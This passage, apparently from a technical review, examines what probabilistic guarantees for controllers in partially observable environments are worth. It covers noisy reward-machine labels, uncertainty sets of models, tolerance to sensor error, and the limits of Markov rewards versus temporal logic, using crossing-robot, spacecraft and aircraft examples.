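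The third method computes the belief over machine states from the whole history. For mining, it only needs to count the first dig in each cell. Suppose the robot estimates that each of two cells has gold with probability 0.6, and that their contents are independent. After digging in one, it has gold with probability 0.6, and after digging in both, 0.84. Each move reduces the reward by 0.02, so ignoring discounting, the second cell is worth a detour of up to 12 moves. A robot that thresholds never makes the detour, because after the first dig it is already certain that it has gold. Robots trained with the third method did dig in several cells.

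The same errors appeared in larger tasks with image observations. In one task, a car had to fetch a package along a road with a traffic light, and it was penalized on returning home if it had run a red light. Its only camera faced forwards. With thresholded labels, the car often reversed through the red light, so it couldn't see the colour. In another task, an agent had to leave a house with the kitchen clean, and each of three chores was already done with probability one third. With independent updating, the agent often waited in the foyer and never entered the kitchen. Ten steps of waiting would raise the computed probability that a given chore was done from 0.33 to 0.98.

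For the larger tasks, Li and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the reward machine's state, using 2,000 correctly labelled episodes from a random policy. Averaged over eight runs, agents with this network did about as well as agents that saw the true labels, while a general-purpose recurrent agent that did not use the reward machine made little progress. The network has to be trained separately for each reward machine. They also warn that it may be inaccurate for transitions that are rare in the data, and rare transitions are often the important ones in safety work.

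### Learning the task from noisy labels

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that a designer supplies the reward machine. Its program, Prob-IRM, learns the machine from noisy labels while the agent learns its policy. For each recorded run, it draws ten possible sequences of true labels, then searches for a small machine that explains most of them. It learns a new machine when the current one predicts run outcomes too poorly. The agent has to know for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded.

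Detections of rare events are less reliable than a sensor's accuracy suggests. In one example, an office has 108 cells, two of which contain a coffee machine. The coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not there is coffee. If the robot is equally likely to be in any cell, a detection has only a 0.65 probability of being correct, because 106 cells can produce false alarms and only two can produce true detections.

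The experiments vary this probability, which Parac and colleagues call sensor confidence, rather than the sensor's raw accuracy. In the 108-cell office, a confidence of 0.8 requires a sensor that is right about 99.5 per cent of the time. In the main tests, usually only the sensor for the first step of the task was noisy. Prob-IRM solved all three office tasks at confidences of 1.0 and 0.9, but at 0.8 it did worse on the hardest task, visiting four places in order. With five places its performance collapsed, because runs with no labelling errors become rarer as tasks get longer. An older method that assumes its labels are correct did well on the office tasks without noise and much worse with it.

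Thresholding either worked or failed completely. When detections had a confidence of 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 accepted them and the agent learned the task, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected them all and the agent had nothing to learn from.

In another test, the sensors for coffee, the office and the hazard cells were all noisy, and the learned machine did better than a handwritten one that stated the task correctly. With the handwritten machine, small false-alarm probabilities added up until the agent believed it had finished, which ended the run early. With the learned machine, this belief built up more slowly. The learned machine was better suited to the detectors, but that doesn't make it a better statement of what the designer wanted. A proof about it would not automatically apply to the original task.

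Prob-IRM also uses the independent update that Li and colleagues criticise. Suppose the robot stays in one cell and the 99 per cent coffee sensor fires twice. The correct probability of coffee is 0.995 if the sensor's errors are independent, and 0.65 if the second detection only repeats the first. The update gives 0.88, which is wrong in both cases. If the sensor fires once and then stays silent, independent errors should bring the probability back to 0.02, but the update leaves it at 0.65 because it can't reverse a step the machine has already made. Li and colleagues prove that in some POMDPs this update can't give the right belief with any classifier of individual labels. Parac and colleagues acknowledge the overestimate but found that it had little effect in their experiments.

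### Modelling the detector's errors

A designer who wants a guarantee about the world can leave the true labels on the hidden states and treat the detector's output as an observation. Anything that makes the detector's errors recur, such as fog, then becomes part of the hidden state. The ordinary belief update accounts for the correlation between errors, and the formula still refers to actual collisions.

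Suppose there is fog at the crossing on 10 per cent of attempts, and that in fog every look repeats the first reading. The robot crosses after n "clear" readings in a row, so its collision probability is

0.2 × (0.9 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.1).

With two readings this is 0.0038, nearly twice the original figure of 0.002 but still under the limit of 0.005. A third reading reduces it to 0.0022. Further readings can never bring it below 0.002, whereas the model with independent errors gives 0.00002 after four readings. To go lower, the robot needs a sensor that works in fog or a rule against crossing in it. The calculation also depends on how often there is fog and how often the sensor errs, and a designer who knows these only roughly has to use ranges.

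## What a certificate is worth when the model is approximate

A designer who knows a probability only roughly can give it a range, such as a false "clear" rate between 0.1 and 0.3, and look for a policy that works anywhere in that range. Each choice of values within the ranges is a separate POMDP. Together these POMDPs form an uncertainty set, U, which the designer assumes to contain the true system. A certificate for a policy π is then a conditional statement. If the true system is in U, the policy meets the specification φ with probability at least p, because

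Pr(φ | M, π) ≥ p for every model M in U.

The calculations in the earlier sections mostly used a set U containing a single model. A larger U is more likely to contain the true system, but the proof still covers only the models in U. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write that provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system". The designer therefore needs separate evidence that the true system is in U.

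Doubt about whether the set U contains the true system can add more to the overall risk bound than the risk proven within U. Suppose a proof limits the collision probability to 0.005 for every system in U, and the designer is 95 per cent sure that U contains the true system. The proof sets no limit outside U, so the overall bound is 0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05, or about 0.055. Halving the proven limit to 0.0025 reduces this only to 0.052. Keeping the original limit but becoming 99 per cent sure of the set reduces it to 0.015.

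### How the crossing model can be wrong

A model can have wrong probabilities, leave out states or transitions, or treat events as independent when they are not. Using ranges of probabilities handles the first error well but the other two poorly.

Suppose the crossing robot's sensor reads "clear" on 30 per cent of looks at an occupied crossing, instead of 10 per cent, but still reads "clear" on 90 per cent of looks at a clear one. The robot that crosses after two "clear" readings in a row now collides with probability 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018, nine times the certified 0.002 and above the limit of 0.005.

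| "Clear" readings required | Collision probability, error rate 0.1 | Collision probability, error rate 0.3 | Collision probability, one shared error at rate 0.1 | Success probability, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.02 | 0.648 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.0054 | 0.02 | 0.583 |
| 4 | 0.00002 | 0.0016 | 0.02 | 0.525 |

If the designer knows only that the error rate is between 0.1 and 0.3, the worst case is 0.3 and the robot needs four readings. Its success probability falls from 0.648 to 0.525, even if the true rate is 0.1.

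A robot that can look any number of times can gain robustness by taking longer, without giving up so many crossings. The counter that crosses when "clear" readings lead by two has a collision probability of 0.031 at the higher error rate, compared with 0.018 for the simpler rule. If the robot waits for a lead of five in either direction, the collision probability falls to 0.0029 and the success probability is just under the maximum of 0.8. On a clear crossing this takes about six looks on average.

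Suppose the error rate is 0.1 after all, but there is a 1 per cent chance that a car arrives between the last look and the crossing. The model has no transition from "clear" to "occupied", so no range for the sensor's error rate can account for the arriving car. With two readings, the true collision probability is 0.0085. Five readings lower it to 0.0047, but only because the robot crosses less often. About 1 per cent of its crossings still end in a collision.

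Wrongly assuming that errors are independent is harder still to correct for. If every reading repeats the first error, as in the fog, the collision probability stays at 0.02, or at 0.06 if the error rate is 0.3, and no number of readings brings it within the limit. An error range of 0.1 to 0.3 for each reading doesn't cover this case, because after one shared error the probability of the next is one. The designer has to make the fog part of the hidden state, as before, or let the range for later readings extend to one.

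### Small errors over long runs

The crossing robot finishes after a few steps, but for a robot that patrols for months, even a tiny error in the model can matter. Suppose collisions are impossible in the model but have a one-in-a-million chance of happening at each step in the true system. The probability of a safe run is 0.99 over 10,000 steps. Over an infinite run it is zero, although the model gives □¬collision a probability of one. Making the error a thousand times smaller would delay the collision, but the probability that an infinite run is safe would still be zero.

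A guarantee about a finite mission doesn't have this problem, because a small enough error in the model changes the result only a little. Discounting has a similar effect, because a discount factor of 0.95 is equivalent to stopping with probability 0.05 at every step. The chance of a collision before such a stop is about 0.00002. A designer who wants a guarantee to hold despite small modelling errors should therefore state how long it covers, even if the robot will keep working afterwards.

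### Searching for a robust controller

*Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that searches for one controller to meet a specification in every model of an uncertainty set. Each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit, and the set includes every choice of probabilities within these limits that adds up to one. If the sensor's accuracy is uncertain, the method first moves that uncertainty into the transitions by adding states. The specification sets a minimum for the expected reward collected before the agent reaches a goal, and a minimum probability of reaching the goal is a special case.

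The designer fixes the number of memory nodes, and a program forms the product of the POMDP and the controller's memory. The program then has to choose the probability of each action after each observation and calculate a worst-case value r(s) for each state s. Where chance determines the next state, the values must satisfy

r(s) ≤ R(s) + Σ P(s, s′) r(s′) for every allowed P.

The intervals contain infinitely many choices of P, so there are infinitely many constraints. Researchers imagine an opponent, called nature, that picks the worst probabilities for the agent. For intervals, these are easy to find. Suppose a state has three possible successors with values 1, 0.5 and 0, each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. Nature gives the worst successor 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, so the worst-case value is 0.3. Linear programming duality, a standard optimisation technique, expresses this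 worst case with a finite number of linear constraints and some extra variables.

The constraints for the agent's own choices are still difficult to solve because they multiply action probabilities by state values, and both are unknown. The method replaces each product with a linear approximation around the current controller and solves the resulting linear program. The approximation is accurate only near that controller, so the method limits how far the next controller may differ from it.

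After each round, a verification step holds the new controller fixed and calculates its exact worst-case value over the whole set. If the value meets the specification, the program returns the controller. If the value has improved but still falls short, the program keeps the controller and allows a larger change next time. Otherwise it goes back to the previous controller and allows a smaller change. If the allowed change becomes tiny before a controller meets the specification, the program stops.

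The certificate comes entirely from the verification step, so a poor approximation can make the search miss a good controller but can't cause a bad one to be certified. If the search fails, the designer still has a worst-case value for the last controller but doesn't know whether a better one exists.

### Transitions that appear or vanish

Cubuktepe and colleagues assume that each transition is either possible in every model in the set or impossible in every model. A transition's probability interval must therefore have a lower limit above zero, unless both limits are zero.

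A robot that keeps trying to open a door shows why this assumption matters. If each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.001 and 0.5, the robot gets through with probability one in every model. If the lower limit is zero, the set includes a model in which the door never opens, and the worst-case probability drops from one to zero. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that the problem without this assumption is different and theoretically harder.

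Under this assumption, widening the intervals also can't add a transition that the designer left out. The designer has to think of the missing transition, such as the car that arrives after the last look, and then add it with a probability between, say, one in a billion and one in a hundred.

The set can also consist of separate models that don't all allow the same moves. Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* describes a robot whose path may be blocked by a rock in an unknown place. Each position of the rock gives a different POMDP, and the aim is one controller that works in all of them. This approach covers only the rock positions included in the set.

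### The spacecraft and aircraft results

In the spacecraft study from the first section, the spacecraft can follow any of 36 predefined orbits, and its sensors distinguish only 40 places in each. Cubuktepe and colleagues let the probability that a switch reaches the intended orbit range from 0.50 to 0.95, and they used the same range for the probability that the spacecraft correctly locates other objects. The largest product of model and memory had about 349,000 states.

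They also computed controllers for models with a single value for each probability and tested these controllers on the uncertain models, where every one failed to meet the objective. Ignoring the uncertainty raised the worst-case probability of a close encounter by up to 60 percentage points. Robust controllers took about ten times as long to compute.

In a second test, the aim was to use little fuel, and the range was only 0.90 to 0.95. A close encounter counted as 10,000 newton-seconds of fuel, far more than any change of orbit. The worst-case expected fuel use, including this penalty, was 178 newton-seconds without memory and 153 with five memory nodes. Numerical problems disrupted verification for the two models that divided the orbits more finely, so they have no comparable certificate.

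The aircraft study has 476,009 states. An aircraft must reach a target while staying at least 400 feet from an intruder, whose position it can measure only to within 300 feet. The pilot responds to an instruction with a probability between 0.70 and 0.90. The intruder accelerates in a particular direction with a probability that lies in one of three ranges:

- A1: 0.2 to 0.8
- A2: 0.3 to 0.7
- A3: 0.4 to 0.6

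The paper gives the worst-case success probabilities as 0.997 for A1, 0.976 for A2 and 0.76 for A3. This order is very unlikely to be right. Every model in A3 is also in A1, so a controller that achieves 0.997 throughout A1 must achieve at least 0.997 throughout A3. The search finds only local optima, so it could in principle have found a poor controller for A3, but the paper more likely lists the figures in reverse. The success probability would then be 0.997 for A3, the narrowest range, and 0.76 for A1, the widest.

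Cubuktepe and colleagues also tested the A3 controller on A1, where it guaranteed only a 0.55 probability of success. If the order is indeed reversed, planning for the wider range raised that guarantee to 0.76. A 24 per cent worst-case chance of failure would still be unacceptable in aviation. To get a useful guarantee, the designer would need better evidence about how intruders behave, a better sensor or a less demanding task.

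### Fixed and changing probabilities

An interval doesn't specify whether the unknown probability stays the same throughout a run. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, while wind makes it drift with a probability that changes during the flight. Some cases fall in between, such as a city that tries several positions for its drone monitors before settling on one.

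When the agent sees the state and the intervals for different states and actions are independent, the distinction doesn't affect the best guaranteed value. Garud Iyengar proved this in 2005 for finite runs and discounted rewards. The agent then needs no memory, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice when the agent returns to a state. In a POMDP the agent usually needs memory, so it may act differently on a second visit, and a different probability may then be the worst one for it.

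In an example by Bovy and colleagues, the agent receives one of two signals with equal probability and later chooses between two actions. An unknown probability q, between 0.1 and 0.9, affects the reward after either signal. The worst value for the agent is q = 0.1 after the first signal and q = 1/3 after the second. The agent can guarantee an expected reward of 66⅔ if q must be the same after either signal, but only 65½ if q can depend on the signal.

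The gap is small here, but another of their assumptions can matter much more. In a second example, one unknown probability p affects both of the agent's actions. If nature chooses p after seeing the action, it picks 0.1 against one action and 0.9 against the other, and the agent can guarantee only 30. If nature must choose first, its best choice is 0.5 and the agent can guarantee 150. The agent sees the state in this example, so the gap comes from the link between the two actions, not from partial observability.

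*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives a more physical example of fixed and changing errors. A rover must decide whether to drive through a sandy corridor or take a longer route. The sand is passable if its grains are either large and smooth or small and angular. The rover measures grain size first, then texture.

Suppose the grains are large and angular, so the rover should stay out. It enters the sand if exactly one of its two readings, size or texture, is wrong. The worst texture sensor is therefore inaccurate after a correct size reading and accurate after a wrong one, which is possible only if its error rate can depend on the size reading. When each observation probability may be off by up to 0.1, the rover's worst-case probability of entering the sand is 0.196 for fixed errors and 0.207 for changing ones. Averaged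 over all four kinds of sand, the policy's worst-case value is 0.8521 for fixed errors and 0.8466 for changing ones.

A guarantee that holds for changing probabilities also holds for fixed ones, since fixed probabilities are a special case. It is the safer choice when a designer doesn't know which assumption is right, though it may be too pessimistic. Bovy and colleagues classify the method of Cubuktepe and colleagues as one for fixed probabilities. However, the product contains a copy of each transition for every memory node, and the verification step takes the worst case separately for each copy. The method's lower bounds therefore also hold if the probabilities change within their intervals.

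For the crossing robot that needs several "clear" readings in a row, the two assumptions give the same collision probability. At an occupied crossing, a "clear" reading is always the worst outcome, so the worst-case error rate is 0.3 for every reading. Even a changing rate can't reproduce the shared errors that fog causes, because the chance of another error never exceeds 0.3.

### How much sensor error a policy tolerates

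Often nobody can say in advance how wrong a model might be. Kraske and colleagues therefore start from a finished policy and the largest loss of value that the designer will accept, and calculate how large an error δ in the observation model the policy can tolerate. The loss stays within the accepted limit in every model whose observation probabilities each differ from the original by at most δ, as long as none of them changes from zero to nonzero or the reverse.

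The crossing shows how this works. The two-reading rule has a collision probability of 0.002 and the limit is 0.005, so the designer can accept an increase of 0.003. In the worst case the false "clear" rate is 0.1 + δ, and the robot collides with probability 0.2 × (0.1 + δ)². A larger δ can only make the worst case worse, so a program can find the largest acceptable δ by bisection, which means repeatedly halving the interval that contains the answer:

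1. At δ = 0.5 the collision probability is 0.072, which is too high.
2. At 0.25 it is 0.0245, and at 0.125 it is 0.0101, both still too high.
3. At 0.0625 it is 0.0053, just over the limit.
4. At 0.03125 it is 0.0034, which is acceptable, so the answer lies between 0.03125 and 0.0625.

Further halving gives δ = 0.058, or a false "clear" rate of about 0.158. The three-reading rule tolerates a rate of 0.292.

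Policies with similar certificates can have very different tolerances. A robot with a better sensor, which gives a false "clear" only 1 per cent of the time, can cross after one reading with the same collision probability of 0.002. But it tolerates a false-clear rate of only 0.025, so its δ is 0.015, about a quarter of the two-reading rule's. The counter that waits for a lead of two gets across more often than the two-reading rule but tolerates less sensor error, with a δ of 0.038.

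For larger problems, the hard part is calculating the worst case for a given δ. If the errors can depend on the history, there is no limit to the number of histories to consider. Kraske and colleagues prove that the worst case is no worse when the errors depend on the whole history than when they depend only on the controller's current memory node. Their program builds a Markov chain that splits each step in two, first moving the state and then using an observation to move the memory node. The intervals apply only to the second part, so the sensor's errors can vary without changing how the state moves. The calculation takes time polynomial in the size of this chain.

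Fixed errors are harder to handle because the error rate must be the same at every memory node where the agent takes the same action in the same state. No algorithm can handle them in polynomial time unless P = NP, and the known upper bound is exponential in the number of unknown probabilities. The tolerance for changing errors is never larger than the tolerance for fixed errors, so a designer can safely use it instead. In the rover example, a 10 per cent loss of value corresponds to a δ of 0.1006 for changing errors and 0.1078 for fixed ones.

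On a 7 × 7 version of the rock-sampling problem, the program for changing errors took about six minutes, while the one for fixed errors took three and a half hours. The program for changing errors also handled an 8 × 8 version, whose chain has 1.5 million states, in 31 minutes. The program for fixed errors ran out of memory on a tiger problem with only 14 states, because ten unknown probabilities affected the result.

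The proofs guarantee a safe δ if the program calculates every worst case exactly. The published programs calculate these worst cases to within one part in ten million, so a δ they return can slightly exceed the true limit. This hardly matters for the designer's decision, but a strict certificate would need a small extra margin.

The error a policy can tolerate varies a great deal between problems. In the tiger problem, an error of 0.003 in the observation probabilities can reduce the policy's value by 5 per cent, and an error of 0.047 can reduce it by 85 per cent. In the 5 × 5 rock problem, the policy's value falls by 5 per cent only when the error reaches 0.14, and even the worst possible sensor model reduces it by no more than 35 per cent.

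Kraske and colleagues also analysed three practical examples:

- A rover policy tolerates a δ of 0.2 if the designer accepts a 20 per cent loss of value. When the corridor is passable, sensor errors mostly send the rover on the longer route, and it still arrives. When the corridor is blocked, they send it into the sand.
- A cancer-screening policy uses a test that misses 20 per cent of early cancers and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of healthy patients. The policy achieves 98.53 quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length and quality of life. The worst possible errors in the test would cost about 48 of these.
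- Two policies for inspecting factory parts each accept about one faulty part in 100. One relies on a machine that is 99 per cent accurate, and the other is designed for a machine that is about 90 per cent accurate. The second tolerates much more measurement error, much as the two-reading rule does at the crossing.

The single number δ allows the same deviation for every sensor reading in every state, although some errors matter far more than others. At the crossing, false "clear" readings cause collisions, while false "occupied" readings only make the robot give up. Kraske and colleagues note that their method doesn't identify which probabilities matter most. The method also assumes the transition probabilities are correct, so it would not account for the car that arrives after the robot's last look.

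Even so, a tolerance gives the designer something specific to test. The two-reading rule needs a false "clear" rate below 0.158. If 300 looks at an occupied crossing produce at most 36 false "clear" readings, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below this limit. A sensor with a true rate of 0.1 would pass this test about nine times in ten. Testing the whole robot instead would take the 598 collision-free attempts mentioned earlier. The sensor test needs fewer trials because it relies on the model for the rest of the argument, including the assumptions that crossings are occupied 20 per cent of the time and that errors on successive looks are independent.

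## Temporal logic and reward as ways of stating the same task

So far, the designer of the crossing robot has set a limit of 0.005 on the collision probability and chosen the policy that gets the robot across most often within that limit. A designer who uses a reward function has to express the same goal by assigning a number to each outcome. Suppose the robot receives 1 for getting across, 0 for giving up, and −C for a collision. The designer then needs a value of C that keeps the collision probability below 0.005.

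### A penalty instead of a limit

Take the rule that crosses after n "clear" readings in a row and gives up at any other reading, and suppose that looking is free. The expected reward of this rule is

0.8 × 0.9ⁿ − 0.2 × 0.1ⁿ × C.

This comes to 0.72 − 0.02C for one reading, 0.648 − 0.002C for two and 0.583 − 0.0002C for three. Two readings beat one when C is above 4, and they beat three when C is below 36. Every penalty between 4 and 36 therefore leads to the same rule and the same collision probability, 0.002. The designer can find this range only by solving the model, and it changes with the sensor:

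| Penalty C | Best n, false "clear" rate 0.1 | Collision probability | Best n, false "clear" rate 0.3 | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.002 | 3 | 0.0054 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.002 | 4 | 0.0016 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.0002 | 5 | 0.0005 |

A penalty of 10 keeps the robot within the limit with the better sensor but not with the worse one, even if the planner knows the correct error rate in both cases. Given a limit of 0.005 instead of a penalty, the planner would have switched to four readings. Both calculations rely on the model, but a limit lets the designer set the accepted risk directly. With a penalty, the designer sets how heavily a collision counts relative to a crossing, and the resulting risk depends on both that weighting and the sensor.

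Sometimes a designer cares about how many successful crossings are lost for each collision avoided. With the worse sensor, a fourth reading lowers the probability of a collision by 0.0038 and the probability of a successful crossing by 0.058, so about 15 crossings are lost for each collision avoided. The fourth reading is required because, with three, the collision probability exceeds the limit by 0.0004. A designer who thinks a collision is only ten times as bad as a successful crossing is good would not take the fourth reading.

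If the robot can look as often as it likes without losing reward, waiting for a larger lead of "clear" readings always makes success more likely and a collision less likely. No rule is therefore best, and as the required lead grows, the expected reward approaches 0.8 whatever the penalty C.

### Rankings that a reward cannot produce

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a single Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, can rank all policies in the order the designer wants. One of their rankings corresponds to the designer's limit. It places policies that break the limit below all those that meet it, and orders those that meet it by how well they do the task.

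In the crossing example, no penalty C can reproduce this ranking. Crossing after one reading breaks the limit, so it has to rank below giving up immediately, which requires 0.72 − 0.02C < 0, or C > 36. Two readings also have to rank above three, since both rules meet the limit and two readings get the robot across more often. That requires C < 36. Skalse and Abate prove a general version for MDPs. If any Markov reward produces such a ranking, then some weighted sum of the two original quantities also does, and a weighted sum works only in trivial cases.

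The limit also permits the earlier mixture of one and two readings, which has a collision probability of exactly 0.005. No penalty makes it the only optimal policy, because it maximises the expected reward among these rules only when C is exactly 4, and then it ties with both of the rules it mixes.

These results are about the ranking of all policies, not just the best one. Skalse and Abate point out that for any deterministic policy based on the current state, some reward makes that policy optimal. They ask for the whole ranking because learning programs rarely find the optimal policy in a complex task, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. With C = 10, for example, crossing after one reading scores 0.52 and giving up scores 0, so a learner that crossed after one reading would appear to be doing fairly well while taking four times the permitted risk.

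A Markov reward can't express some tasks because it has no memory. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. It also describes a task in which the agent must choose different actions in two states. Suppose a robot visits two rooms in turn and must turn left in either one of them and right in the other. If both acceptable policies are worth 10, the rewards for the four possible turns add up to 20. The two unacceptable policies, always left and always right, use the same four turns, so they are also worth 20 between them. At least one is therefore worth 10 or more, so the reward can't make only the acceptable policies best.

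A reward machine could remember the first turn and solve this problem, and an LTL formula could state the task directly. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that, for a known environment, finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. But they prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments and no single reward that works in both, which is a problem for a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face.

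In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, a cautious designer prefers a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists model this preference by rescaling the total so that large amounts count for less. Skalse and Abate prove that with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce such a rescaling for all possible runs. They also consider the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start". Whether the agent could return depends on which moves are possible, not only on the moves it makes. No single reward expresses this in every environment, and LTL can't express it either, because an LTL formula describes only what happens on a run.

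### Rankings that a formula cannot produce

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating a task, for policies that depend only on the current state. They find that LTL and Markov rewards can each produce rankings of these policies that the other can't.

LTL's weakness is that each run either satisfies the formula or doesn't. Suppose a robot can choose among three routes that always take 10, 20 and 30 minutes. Each route produces a single run, so it satisfies a formula with probability zero or one, and no formula can rank all three. "Arrive within 15 minutes" ranks the first route above the other two but leaves those two tied, whereas a reward of −1 per minute ranks all three.

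Rewards can also set how heavily to penalize things that a formula can only permit or forbid. If each look at the crossing takes time, the designer can subtract a penalty for it. The robot looks once under the one-reading rule and 1.74 times on average under the two-reading rule. With C = 10, the second reading is worth taking as long as the penalty per look is less than 0.146. LTL can limit the robot to two looks, but it can't express how much a look must raise the chance of success to be worth taking.

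A formula, on the other hand, can sharply distinguish policies that are almost identical. As with the patrolling robot earlier, adding a one-in-a-million chance of a violation at each step lowers the probability of satisfying an "always" formula on an endless run from one to zero. Subramani and colleagues show that a discounted reward can't make such a sharp distinction, even with a reward machine, because a tiny change to a policy changes the discounted reward only by a tiny amount.

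The designer's limit of 0.005 is an addition to the LTL formula. Maximising the probability of □¬collision means always preferring 0.999 to 0.998, and Subramani and colleagues prove that no way of scoring individual runs can express "at least this probability, with no credit for more". The designer could also add a limit to an expected reward, so part of the crossing robot's advantage under a limit comes from the constraint rather than the logic.

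### When discounting prefers the wrong policy

An obvious reward for the requirement "eventually reach the goal" is 1 on arrival, but discounting it can rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose a robot can cross a weak bridge, which takes it to the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise collapses. It can also try a stiff door, which opens onto the goal with probability 0.01 at each attempt. The discounted reward can favor the bridge, even though the door better satisfies the requirement, because a robot that keeps trying the door gets through with probability one.

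With a discount factor of 0.95, the bridge is worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If the door opens with probability q at each attempt, it is worth

0.95q ÷ (1 − 0.95(1 − q)),

or 0.16 for q = 0.01. An agent that maximises the reward therefore takes the bridge. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 corrects the order, with 0.909 for the door and 0.899 for the bridge. If the door opens only once in 1,000 attempts, however, its value drops to 0.50 and the bridge wins again.

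Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that changing the reward cannot solve this problem in general. Their model, much like this one, has a quick but risky route and a slow but certain one. For any discount factor and any bounded reward, even one that depends on the whole history, there are transition probabilities for which the best policy under the reward is not the best policy for reaching the goal. A designer who knows the probabilities can choose a discount factor that works, but a learning agent is useful mainly when nobody knows them.

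The discounted ranking is correct for a robot that has a 5 per cent chance of breaking down at each step. But it is a mistake to use a discount factor for mathematical convenience when the robot will have time to wait.

### Why no number of samples is always enough

Discounted rewards have one clear advantage over LTL, which is that they allow a guarantee on how many samples learning will take. A learning algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, after a number of samples fixed in advance, it finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. That number may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee only if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of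 any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula.

Their proof uses two models that are almost impossible to tell apart. In both, an agent waits in a room with two buttons. At each step it presses one of them, and with probability 1 − p nothing happens. In model A, the left button otherwise sends the agent to a good room forever and the right button sends it to a bad room forever. In model B the buttons are the other way round. The formula is "eventually good". The argument has four steps:

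1. The agent leaves the waiting room with probability one, and whichever button it is pressing at that moment leads to the good room in exactly one of the two models. The satisfaction probabilities of any policy in the two models therefore add up to one. The best policy for each model achieves one, so if ε is below one half, no policy is within ε of the best in both.
2. Samples from the two models look the same until one of them shows the agent leaving. The probability that N samples never show this is at least (1 − p)ᴺ.
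3. If the samples never show it, the learner has the same information in both models, so in at least one of them it fails with probability at least one half. Its overall probability of failure there is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ.
4. Keeping this below δ requires N ≥ log(2δ) ÷ log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the learner needs at least 1,609 samples if p is one in a thousand and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Both models have three states and two actions whatever p is, so any number of samples fixed in advance is too few when p is small enough.

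The same two models work for the safety requirement "never enter the bad room". For other formulas that no fixed number of steps can settle, Yang and colleagues find a pattern of labels that can repeat any number of times without determining whether the run will satisfy the formula. They build the waiting room from this pattern and label the two exits so that one leads to satisfaction and the other to violation. They also tested existing learning algorithms and found that the number of samples needed for a good policy rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

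Finite-horizon formulas avoid this problem because a transition too rare to show up in the samples has little effect on the probability of success. Suppose the requirement is to reach the good room within 100 steps, and a policy within 0.01 of the best is good enough. If p is below 0.0001, even the best policy succeeds with probability less than 0.01, so either button is good enough. If p is at least 0.0001, about 16,100 samples leave at most a 20 per cent chance of never seeing an exit, and in that case a guess is right half the time. That number of samples is therefore enough for every p, with at most a 10 per cent chance of choosing a policy that is not good enough.

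Discounted rewards avoid the difficulty in the same way, because events far in the future hardly count. With a reward of 1 for reaching the good room, a discount factor of 0.95 and p equal to one in a million, the better button is worth about 0.00002 and the other is worth nothing. A policy can therefore be nearly optimal for the discounted reward and still satisfy the formula with probability zero. The guarantee of near-optimality is easier to obtain because it covers a different requirement from the formula.

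A designer who knows a little about the environment can still get a guarantee for LTL. For instance, if every possible transition has probability at least 0.001, a learner knows how long to wait before ruling one out. Knowing a bound on the time a good policy takes also helps. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) assumes that the expected time to the target is at most a known number L. It replaces the endless task with one that stops after 2(L + 1)/ε steps, and shows that this changes the probability of success by at most ε/2. With L = 99 and ε = 0.01, the agent has to plan for 20,000 steps.

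### What recent translations guarantee

Researchers still translate formulas into rewards so they can use existing learning programs. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reviews one kind of translation, which adds sink states to the product of the MDP and the automaton. For the formula □◇depot, each visit to the depot could, with probability 0.01, end the run and give a reward of 1. A robot that keeps returning to the depot is then certain to collect the reward.

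A robot that visits 100 times and then breaks down never satisfies the formula, but it collects the reward with probability 0.63, so it ranks above a robot that satisfies the formula with probability 0.5. Reducing the chance that a visit ends the run to 0.001 lowers the first robot's score to 0.095 and corrects the order. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) points out that such translations are correct only past a threshold that depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so a designer can't certify any particular setting in advance.

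Long-run average reward needs no discount factor. Alur and colleagues show that reachability and safety objectives can be translated into it. For "eventually reach the goal", a reward machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after the first arrival, so the average reward equals the probability of arriving. They left open whether a similar translation exists for all of LTL. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that one does, as long as the reward can use finite memory.

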